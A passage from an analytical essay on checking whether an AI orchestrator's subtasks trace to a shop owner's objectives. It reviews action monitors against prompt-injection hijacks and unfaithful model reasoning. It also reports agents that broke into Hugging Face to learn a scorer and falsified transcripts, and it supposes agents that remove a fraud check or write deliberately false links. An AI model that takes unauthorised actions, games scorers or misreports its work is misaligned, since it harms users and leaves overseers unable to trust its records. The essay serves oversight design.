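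Chance could explain much of the main finding, that 13 of the 16 defects had at least a weak effect. Hey and Frattini counted an effect as weak if the middle half of its plausible values excluded zero. A defect with no effect would pass that test about half the time on any one measure of accuracy, and each defect was tested on four. Eight or more of the 16 could therefore have passed by luck. The evidence that scattered requirements do harm is stronger, since the effect was clear on all four measures.

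For the online shop, O1 mentions the checkout page and its loading time, and these words probably also appear in file and setting names. O2, that customers see no change, contains no such words, and almost any file could be relevant to it. Matching five subtasks to two clauses still involves only ten pairs, so a model should make far fewer mistakes there than on iTrust. Matching every file the subagents changed to a clause would be closer to the iTrust task.

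### Judging an action before it happens

A goal-alignment checker is a second model that reads the user's request, a history of what the agent has done, and the agent's proposed next action, then decides whether that action fits the request. Most of these checkers come from security research, where the main worry is that an agent will follow an instruction on a web page or in an email as if the user had given it.

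Meta uses one such checker, AlignmentCheck, as part of a larger set of safeguards. According to *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), it receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier steps and the selected action, including the reasoning the agent wrote before acting. Its instructions are lenient. It should accept an action that is related to the goal but doesn't directly advance it, and when in doubt it should let the action through.

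With Llama 4 Maverick as the checking model, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of hijacked runs in Meta's own test and wrongly flagged 2.5% of normal ones. On AgentDojo, a public test of agents that use tools, it cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 2.9%. The agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 43.1% instead of 47.7%, so the checker wrongly stopped about one in ten runs that would otherwise have succeeded. It checked after each step, and one false alarm was enough to fail a run.

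*The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports an even lower attack success rate on AgentDojo, 2.07%, with GPT-4o completing 69.79% of tasks. Task Shield breaks the request and the agent's actions into small instructions, and a model scores how much each one contributes to the user's goals. The 2024 preprint says that the cost of model calls limited the experiments to one benchmark and one family of models.

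These tests cover actions that somebody tricked the agent into taking. In the shop, nobody tricked the subagent that rewrote the product descriptions (T4). Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, include such cases. They study computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and call an action aligned if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent takes it to serve the user's instruction, rather than an instruction from somewhere else.
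2. It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
3. It can reasonably be seen as contributing, directly or indirectly, to the user's task.

An action can be aligned even if it is inefficient or unsuccessful. By this definition, the private test copy (T5) is aligned because it contributes indirectly, and the new product descriptions are not. Removing the fraud check (T3) meets the third condition, so the verdict depends on whether the checker recognises that the shop's owner wouldn't want the consequences.

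Three people labelled each of 2,264 actions from recorded runs, of which 1,000 were misaligned. Ning and colleagues tested their checker, DeAction, against an adapted version of Task Shield and InferAct, which infers the agent's task from its behaviour and compares it with the request. DeAction quickly approves actions that clearly belong to the task and analyses the rest in more detail. All the figures below are for GPT-5.1 Thinking as the checking model. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

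| Checker | Precision | Recall | Aligned actions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction | 89.9% | 76.8% | 6.8% |
| Task Shield, adapted | 61.3% | 73.6% | 36.8% |
| InferAct | 56.0% | 70.1% | 43.6% |

Task Shield and InferAct were designed for agents that work with text, which may explain part of the gap. DeAction itself did worst on actions that were merely irrelevant to the task, the kind that matters most here. It detected 68% of them, compared with 90% of actions that followed a malicious instruction and 74% of those that did harm by mistake. Weighted by the number of actions, these figures average about 81%, not the 76.8% in the table, so they probably come from a different setting. The order is still plausible, since an instruction planted on a web page leaves visible evidence and an unnecessary step may leave none.

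### Judging the plan after the run

In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (GPA stands for goal, plan and action), Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) use several AI models as judges to evaluate a whole run after it has ended. Each judge has a narrow task, such as checking whether the agent chose the right tools or repeated work. The researchers tested six such judges on 59 recorded runs of a research system in which a manager agent delegates to a search agent. Together, the six judges caught 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked, while a single general judge caught 154.

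Two of the judges come close to a trace check. One checks plan adherence, meaning whether the agent did what it had planned. It caught 58 of 65 such errors, but about half of its 111 flags matched no error that people had marked. Because it compares the work with the agent's own plan, it would have no reason to flag an orchestrator that planned to rewrite the product descriptions and had a subagent do so, even if the user never asked for the rewrite.

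The plan quality judge comes closer to testing whether each subtask is justified. It checks, among other things, whether the plan divides the goal into the smallest set of workable subtasks, which resembles the minimality condition in KAOS. It caught 10 of the 14 errors that people had marked, but 17 of its 27 flags matched none of them. Its true precision may be higher, because Jia, Huang and colleagues found that the judges sometimes flagged real errors that people had missed.

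The figures for this judge are very uncertain because they are based on only 14 errors. Its scores also varied the most when Jia, Huang and colleagues had each judge score the same runs five times. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between repetitions, it reached 0.63, compared with 0.93 for the efficiency judge. A more detailed set of scoring rules, developed with an automatic method, raised this to 0.81. It seems harder to judge consistently whether a plan is good than whether a step was redundant.

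### How many flags would be false?

A checker's precision depends on how common the problem is. In the data that Ning and colleagues labelled, 44% of the actions were misaligned, surely far more than in ordinary use.

Suppose an orchestrator creates 1,000 subtasks and a checker is as accurate on subtasks as DeAction was on actions. The checker would catch 76.8% of the off-goal subtasks, meaning those that don't serve the user's goal, and wrongly flag 6.8% of the useful ones. The table shows the results for different shares of off-goal subtasks.

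| Off-goal share | Off-goal subtasks flagged | Useful subtasks flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44%, as in the labelled data | 339 of 442 | 38 of 558 | 10% |
| 20% | 154 of 200 | 55 of 800 | 26% |
| 5% | 38 of 50 | 65 of 950 | 63% |
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 68 of 990 | 90% |

The 5% row is probably closest to an agent that sometimes does unrequested work. In *SNARE*, about a fifth of runs on harmless requests included something unauthorised. If every run had five subtasks, and one was off-goal in each of those runs, about 4% of all subtasks would be off-goal. At 5%, the owner would have to read 103 flagged subtasks to find 38 bad ones, and the check would miss the other 12.

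False alarms matter more than missed cases here. A checker with AlignmentCheck's figures, 83% detection and 2.5% false alarms, would raise 42 correct flags and 24 false ones at the same 5%. A checker with the adapted Task Shield's figures would raise 37 correct flags and about 350 false ones.

The false alarm rate may be lower in ordinary use than in the labelled data, because Ning and colleagues removed trivial steps, such as waiting, before labelling. With GPT-5.1 Instant, DeAction wrongly flagged about 25% of aligned actions in the labelled data. With the same model, it flagged 16% of all steps on OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks with no attacks, so its false alarm rate was lower there even if every flag was false.

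An agent can continue working after a false flag. DeAction gives the agent its reason for flagging an action, and the agent can propose another, up to three times. In the live tests, 78% of flagged actions led to one that DeAction accepted, and the agents completed about as many OSWorld tasks as without it. DeAction took about 7 seconds per step, a quarter of the total time. Because DeAction also judged the revised actions, the 78% doesn't show how many revisions were improvements.

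### When an agent gives its own reasons

In the record proposed for the shop's subtasks, the orchestrator writes the reason for each subtask. To be useful, that reason should be true and should be what actually led the orchestrator to create the subtask.

Anthropic tested the second condition in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. In the rest, the reasoning gave other reasons for the answer, although the hint had evidently influenced it.

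These models date from early 2025, and using a hint in a quiz is very different from deciding to create a subtask. Later in 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested hints that a model could use only by working something out, and the written reasoning nearly always revealed the hint. This suggests that written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the decision. An orchestrator doesn't need much reasoning to add a subtask like T4, so its stated reason for T4 may be less trustworthy, as with the simple hints.

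The reason an agent gives can also be false even when the agent reports it honestly. Chennabasappa and colleagues give the example of an agent that was ordering Halloween supplies when a search result contained a sentence about wanting to start over and see a list of saved apartments. The agent concluded that the user had changed the request and went to look up the apartments. Someone reading only that reason would see nothing wrong. A record of the user's exact words would have shown that the user never asked for apartments.

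A model can easily produce plausible reasons, even for wrong links. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests, the prompts asked the model to explain the evidence for the links it proposed, and with the broad prompt, 3,971 of its 4,759 links were wrong. Their debate method depends on this ability, since GPT-5 plays both the debater who argues for the links and the one who argues against them. This is useful when a judge hears both sides, but an orchestrator that justifies its own subtask gives only one.

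For T4, a model could write that shorter product descriptions make the checkout page smaller, so T4 serves O1. That is true if the page displays the descriptions, but T4 would save only a tiny fraction of a second. A reason that includes a number is harder to fake. If the orchestrator has to predict how many seconds T4 will save, the owner can check the prediction against a measurement, and a prediction of 0.001 seconds would look odd next to 0.7 seconds for the images.

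The quality of an agent's reasons also affects checkers that read them, such as AlignmentCheck. Chennabasappa and colleagues argue that reading the agent's reasoning improves detection because agents often state their intentions openly. DeAction looks only at the actions and the screen, so it can't be influenced by a misleading reason or benefit from an honest one. Ning and colleagues didn't include AlignmentCheck in their comparison, so it is unclear which approach works better.

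### Do human reviewers repair the links?

Many of the methods above assume that a person will check the results. Banerjee and colleagues prefer the broad prompt partly because an analyst can remove the wrong links afterwards. They count how many links the analyst would have to read, but they don't test whether the analyst makes the right decisions.

In *Automated Requirements Traceability: The Study of Human Analysts* (2010), David Cuddeback, Alex Dekhtyar and Jane Huffman Hayes asked people to correct sets of machine-made links between requirements and tests. The sets varied widely in accuracy, and people generally improved the poor ones but tended to make the good ones worse. The participants were largely students working on a small program, so experienced engineers might do better.

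The same reviewer can have both effects, which makes this result less surprising. Suppose a reviewer reads every proposed link and removes 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. The poor set below is the one the single agent produced for iTrust with the broad prompt. The good set is invented and has 95% precision and 95% recall.

| | Poor set | Good set |
|---|---|---|
| Before review: correct links, wrong links | 245, 1,874 | 272, 14 |
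| After review: correct links, wrong links | 221, 187 | 245, 1 |
| Total mistakes before (wrong and missing links) | 1,915 | 28 |
| Total mistakes after | 252 | 42 |

In the good set, the reviewer removes 13 wrong links and 27 correct ones. Almost every link in that set is correct, so the reviewer has many chances to remove a correct link by mistake. Most links in the poor set are wrong, so the review removes far more wrong links there.

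So a person reviewing an agent's record shouldn't recheck every link when most are already correct. Their time is better spent where something suggests a problem, such as a checker's flag, a missing parent, or a disagreement between a subtask's direct link to the clause and its chain of parents. Checking a random sample of the other links would show whether they are as accurate as assumed. A useful subtask that loses its link looks like an orphan and may be dropped, so a reviewer should also do more than read a link once before removing it, for example by asking the author for evidence.

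People may find it easier to judge an agent's actions than to match requirements with tests. The three people who labelled actions for Ning and colleagues saw each action in context, next to the user's request, and agreed closely, with a score of 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The shop's owner also has knowledge that students checking an unfamiliar program lack, and would probably notice at once that T3 removes the fraud check. But the owner may be a poor judge of whether T2 needs a test copy, and a developer would be a better reviewer for that link.

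## What can pass every trace check and still be wrong?

Work can be harmful or incomplete even when every link in its trace record is correct and a careful person has reviewed them all. A correct link shows only that a subtask serves some clause of the objective.

### Permission and purpose

T3, which removes the shop's fraud check, makes the checkout page faster, and the orchestrator's original plan misses the 2-second target without T3. The problem is that the owner never agreed to it.

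Recent work on agent security separates these two matters. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, set four conditions for each action:

1. The run as a whole serves the user's objective.
2. The action itself serves that objective.
3. The instructions behind the action came from a source whose identity the system has confirmed.
4. Information goes only where the permissions allow.

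In their example, a user asks a cooking assistant to suggest recipes. If the assistant starts comparing flight prices, the run has drifted and fails the first condition. If it switches on the device's microphone to pick up talk about food, the run is still about recipes, but the action fails the second condition.

T3 meets the first condition, since the whole run is an effort to speed up the page. Whether it meets the second depends on how you read that condition. Siu and colleagues define it by whether the action contributes to the objective, and T3 does contribute. But they reject an assistant's use of the microphone because a request for recipes doesn't authorise recording, even though a recorded conversation could help the assistant choose recipes. If the condition also requires authorisation, T3 fails too, but whoever applies the test must already know what the owner authorised.

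Another of their examples shows how hard it is to work out permission from purpose. The user asks the assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe website contains a sentence telling it to use a particular payment method. Paying serves the order, so the first two conditions hold. Siu and colleagues still count this as a violation, because only the user may choose how to pay. Yet in their combined formula, the third condition reads

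source confirmed ∨ action serves the objective

where ∨ means "or". They include the second half so that an assistant can follow a recipe from an unknown website. For the payment, the first half is false and the second is true, so the formula appears to allow the very action that they call a violation.

A separate check on permission is therefore necessary. It can't replace the trace check, because the two find different faults:

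| | The agent may do it | The agent may not do it |
|---|---|---|
| It serves a clause | T1: compress the images | T3: remove the fraud check |
| It serves no clause | T4: rewrite the product descriptions, if the agent has the right to edit them | Read the staff payroll |

An agent should act with the permissions of the person who made the request. Siu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent for all employees' salaries. The user can't access that database, but the agent can, and it may use its own access to answer. In the shop, a part-time assistant who can't change the payment settings shouldn't be able to change them by asking the orchestrator.

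An agent's action can serve a purpose without being permitted. This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and many had recognised that the attack was outside their task.

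A permission check adds fairly little overhead, judging by the monitor that Xu and colleagues tried, but somebody has to list what the agent may not do. If the fraud check is a few lines in a script that T2 has to edit, a rule about files can't protect it.

### Objectives that fit everything

Suppose the owner tells the orchestrator to grow the business. T4 now has a parent, because better descriptions may increase sales. T3 has one too, because some customers give up when a fraud check delays them. Opening a second shop or buying a list of email addresses would also trace to this objective. Backward tracing will find hardly any orphans, and forward tracing will show the objective as covered as soon as one of these subtasks exists.

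Engineers try to keep vague statements out of the top of the hierarchy. In the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to analysing hazards, Leveson and Thomas (2018) tell analysts not to use the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" doesn't identify a condition that somebody could look for, whereas "aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight" does. They report that analysts who began with the vague version struggled with the rest of the work and missed important cases.

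The wording of a requirement may need more than one revision. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) first require an agent that resolves calendar clashes to notify the other attendees "promptly" whenever it changes an event. They then turn this into a rule that a program can check, under which one email to every attendee must directly follow each call to the tool that changes an event.

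For the shop, the owner would have to answer a few questions:

| Question | Possible answer | Subtask it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in what? | Monthly profit after refunds | Selling at a loss to raise turnover |
| How much, and by when? | From £4,000 to £5,000 by 30 June | A loyalty scheme that pays off next year |
| At what cost? | At most £1,500 | A second shop |
| What must stay the same? | Prices and security controls | Removing the fraud check |

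T4 could still qualify under these answers, and perhaps it should, since clearer descriptions might well raise profit. But the orchestrator would now have to estimate the increase, and the owner could compare that estimate with the month's sales.

No source here measures whether people would go to this trouble for an agent, and the signs are not encouraging. SBInet's programme office had professional staff and a written review of its vague requirements, yet it left nearly all of those requirements unchanged. Doshi and colleagues observe that many developers let coding agents act with little oversight. The same researchers recommend giving agents narrow jobs, partly because it is so difficult to state precise requirements for an agent that can do anything.

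The orchestrator could draft the answers and ask the owner to correct them. This saves effort, but the orchestrator may write a clause that suits the subtasks it has already planned. One way to test a draft is to give the checker a few subtasks the owner would plainly refuse, such as moving the shop to another country. If the checker links every one to the clause, the clause is too vague to justify anything.

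The objection is right about vague objectives, and better checking lower in the trace doesn't help. The program should not accept a clause as a parent until the clause has an acceptance test. Some objectives, such as finding out why sales fell, have to stay open. For those, the owner can limit the time and money instead, and review the plan periodically.

### Requirements that nobody wrote

A trace check compares the work with the written requirements, so it can't detect a requirement that nobody wrote. Leveson and Thomas collect cases in which every part of a system did what its designers intended and the result was still a failure. In one, a car rental company in Washington state fitted a device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. This was a sensible way to stop thieves, and an engineer could easily have traced the device to that purpose. But people in that area travel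 by car ferry, and when the ferries moved, the parked cars disabled themselves and blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived.

The Mars Polar Lander's software requirements didn't mention the false landing signals, possibly because engineers changed when the software would start. It was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded, but they decided to start it early to spread the load on the processor. Under DO-178C, that decision would probably have produced a derived requirement, giving the safety assessors a chance to ask what else the sensors might report at that moment.

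Hazard analysis looks for such gaps by starting from harms instead of goals. In the handbook's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), stakeholders first list the losses they could not accept, such as deaths or leaked data. Analysts then list the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. For example, if the hazard is that aircraft come too close together, the constraint is that they keep a minimum distance.

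Next, the analysts map who or what controls each part of the system. For each control action, they ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller omits it, performs it, mistimes it, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for what might cause that to happen.

The analysis keeps trace links of its own, from each constraint to its hazards and from each hazard to its losses. For the shop, it might begin like this:

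| Loss | Hazard | Constraint | Subtask affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop loses money | The shop accepts stolen cards | The shop screens every payment for fraud | T3 |
| A stranger uses the shop's payment account | Anyone can open a page that contains the payment password | Only the shop's staff and agents can open such a page | T5 |
| The shop loses sales | A customer can't pay | The payment button works whenever a customer can see it | T2 |

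The first row leads to a ban on T3 even if the owner never thought to ask for security. The timing question in the last row reveals a problem with T2, which had passed every check. If the payment script loads after the rest of the page, a customer with a slow phone may press the button before the script arrives, and nothing will happen. T7 could easily miss this because it compares the page before and after the work, and the page would look the same.

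STPA can also account for people who had no part in setting the objective. In the calendar example, a user adds an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to colleagues. Telling them the new time is part of the job, so the email would pass a trace check. Doshi and colleagues find the missing requirement by listing what each person values and treating a violation of it as a loss. A leak is a loss for the user, who values privacy, and a late message is a loss for the colleagues, who value prompt notice.

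Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every accident scenario that older hazard analyses found, and others as well, often involving software. But they developed or teach the method, and the comparisons were with other hazard analyses, not with requirements work, so they don't show how much better STPA is than working from goals. What STPA finds also depends on who lists the losses. If nobody who knows about card fraud takes part, the first row of the shop's table may be missing.

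The owner could do the analysis once and attach the constraints to every later objective, since most of the hazards apply to the whole shop and not just to one request. Repeating it for each subtask looks like too much work when an orchestrator creates subtasks in seconds. The list of hazards can be short, since the handbook advises no more than about seven to ten for a whole system.

A language model could help to draft it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes such a tool, and also applies STPA to the tool itself.

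*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) lists hazards such as a model call missing from the log and a system description that someone has altered to steer the analysis. The trace program needs the same scrutiny, since a subagent that starts without a record is also a hazard.

Tracing can't answer this objection by itself, but given a list of constraints from a hazard analysis, it can at least show which subtasks each constraint applies to.

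### Links as a formality

If a program refuses to start a subtask without a link, the easiest way to get past the check is to supply any link. Something similar happened with the commit templates that Fucci and colleagues examined. The best-documented example comes from safety cases, documents that argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. A safety case completed shortly before had concluded that the aircraft was safe. *The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the official inquiry he led, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes him saying that the task became "essentially a paperwork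 and 'tick-box' exercise".

Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) reports that the aircraft's original manufacturers wrote the safety case, and that the crews and engineers at its home base had no part in it. It also reports that about 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed or reduced. If the record showed those risks as open, a forward check would have listed them, and people signed the document anyway. If it showed them as closed, the check would have passed.

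At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. Sujan and colleagues (2016) summarise the wider criticism that safety cases encouraged a tick-box approach, and cite studies that found little evidence of safety cases' value to regulators.

Haddon-Cave also warns about diagrams that resemble a hierarchy of satisfaction arguments, breaking a claim of safety into smaller claims. The people who draw them start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for support, so the diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. An orchestrator works in the same order if it decides on T4 and then looks for T4's parent.

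He nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted them to be short and written by the organisation that runs the equipment, with a major role for its operators. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. A trace record could borrow this idea by listing both the clause each subtask serves and the clause it could damage. For T3 and T4, the second entry is much harder to fill with an empty phrase.

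The owner can also find out whether the links have become a formality by reading a random sample, provided they can recognise an empty link. If a fraction f of the links are empty, a sample of n contains at least one empty link with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. When a tenth are empty, a sample of 10 has a 65% chance of including one, and a sample of 30 has a 96% chance.

These cases concern people under pressure from regulators and deadlines, and they don't show how often an orchestrator would do the same. But an orchestrator can write a plausible reason with almost no effort, so it is safer to assume that some links will be empty.

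### The cost to initiative

Strict linking could also stop agents from doing useful things. Suppose the subagent compressing the images notices that the shop's security certificate expires tonight, after which browsers will warn customers away. Renewing it doesn't serve O1 and doesn't obviously serve O2. A good employee would do something about it, but an agent allowed to work only on linked subtasks might not.

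The derived-requirement route from aviation covers this case. The subagent records the problem and the reason for acting, and a reviewer decides. Reporting a problem should never need a parent, since it changes nothing in the shop. Similarly, in a case from Siu and colleagues, the cooking assistant adds a new frying pan to the order because the recipe recommends it. The purchase goes beyond the request, but asking whether the user wants the pan would do no harm.

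To spare users a flood of such questions, Doshi and colleagues propose four kinds of rule:

| Rule | Calendar agent | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Private details in an email to someone who may not see them | Any change to the fraud check |
| Require | One email to each attendee after a change | A comparison of the page before and after each subtask |
| Allow without asking | The first such email | Reports to the owner; private copies in test mode |
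| Ask the user | Whether to include private details | Other work without a parent |

The scheme was tested in a formal model, not with a working agent. A program searched sequences of tool calls up to a limited length. It quickly found leaks of private data without the rules and found none with them. Under the rules, the modelled agent could still move a meeting and notify everyone, which is modest evidence that firm rules needn't prevent ordinary work.

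Strict linking still does some harm when a decision can't wait. If the owner is asleep and nobody has approved certificate renewals in advance, the shop will lose sales in the morning. The owner can add that rule afterwards, but can't foresee every case. Nobody has measured how many good ideas agents would drop under strict linking. For a shop that takes payments, keeping the fraud check seems worth losing an occasional morning's sales, whereas someone experimenting on a private copy might reasonably let agents work without links.

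### Deliberately false links

All of this assumes that the agent is careless or mistaken. An agent that intends to mislead can write whichever link the checker will accept, so its own records are poor evidence. Even logs may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July incident, though only on a small scale.

The evidence then has to come from places the agent can't write to. For the shop, that means before-and-after copies of the files stored on another system, a load time measured from outside, and the payment company's count of transactions screened for fraud. If that count falls to zero on the day T3 runs, the owner will know what happened, whatever the orchestrator wrote in the reason field.
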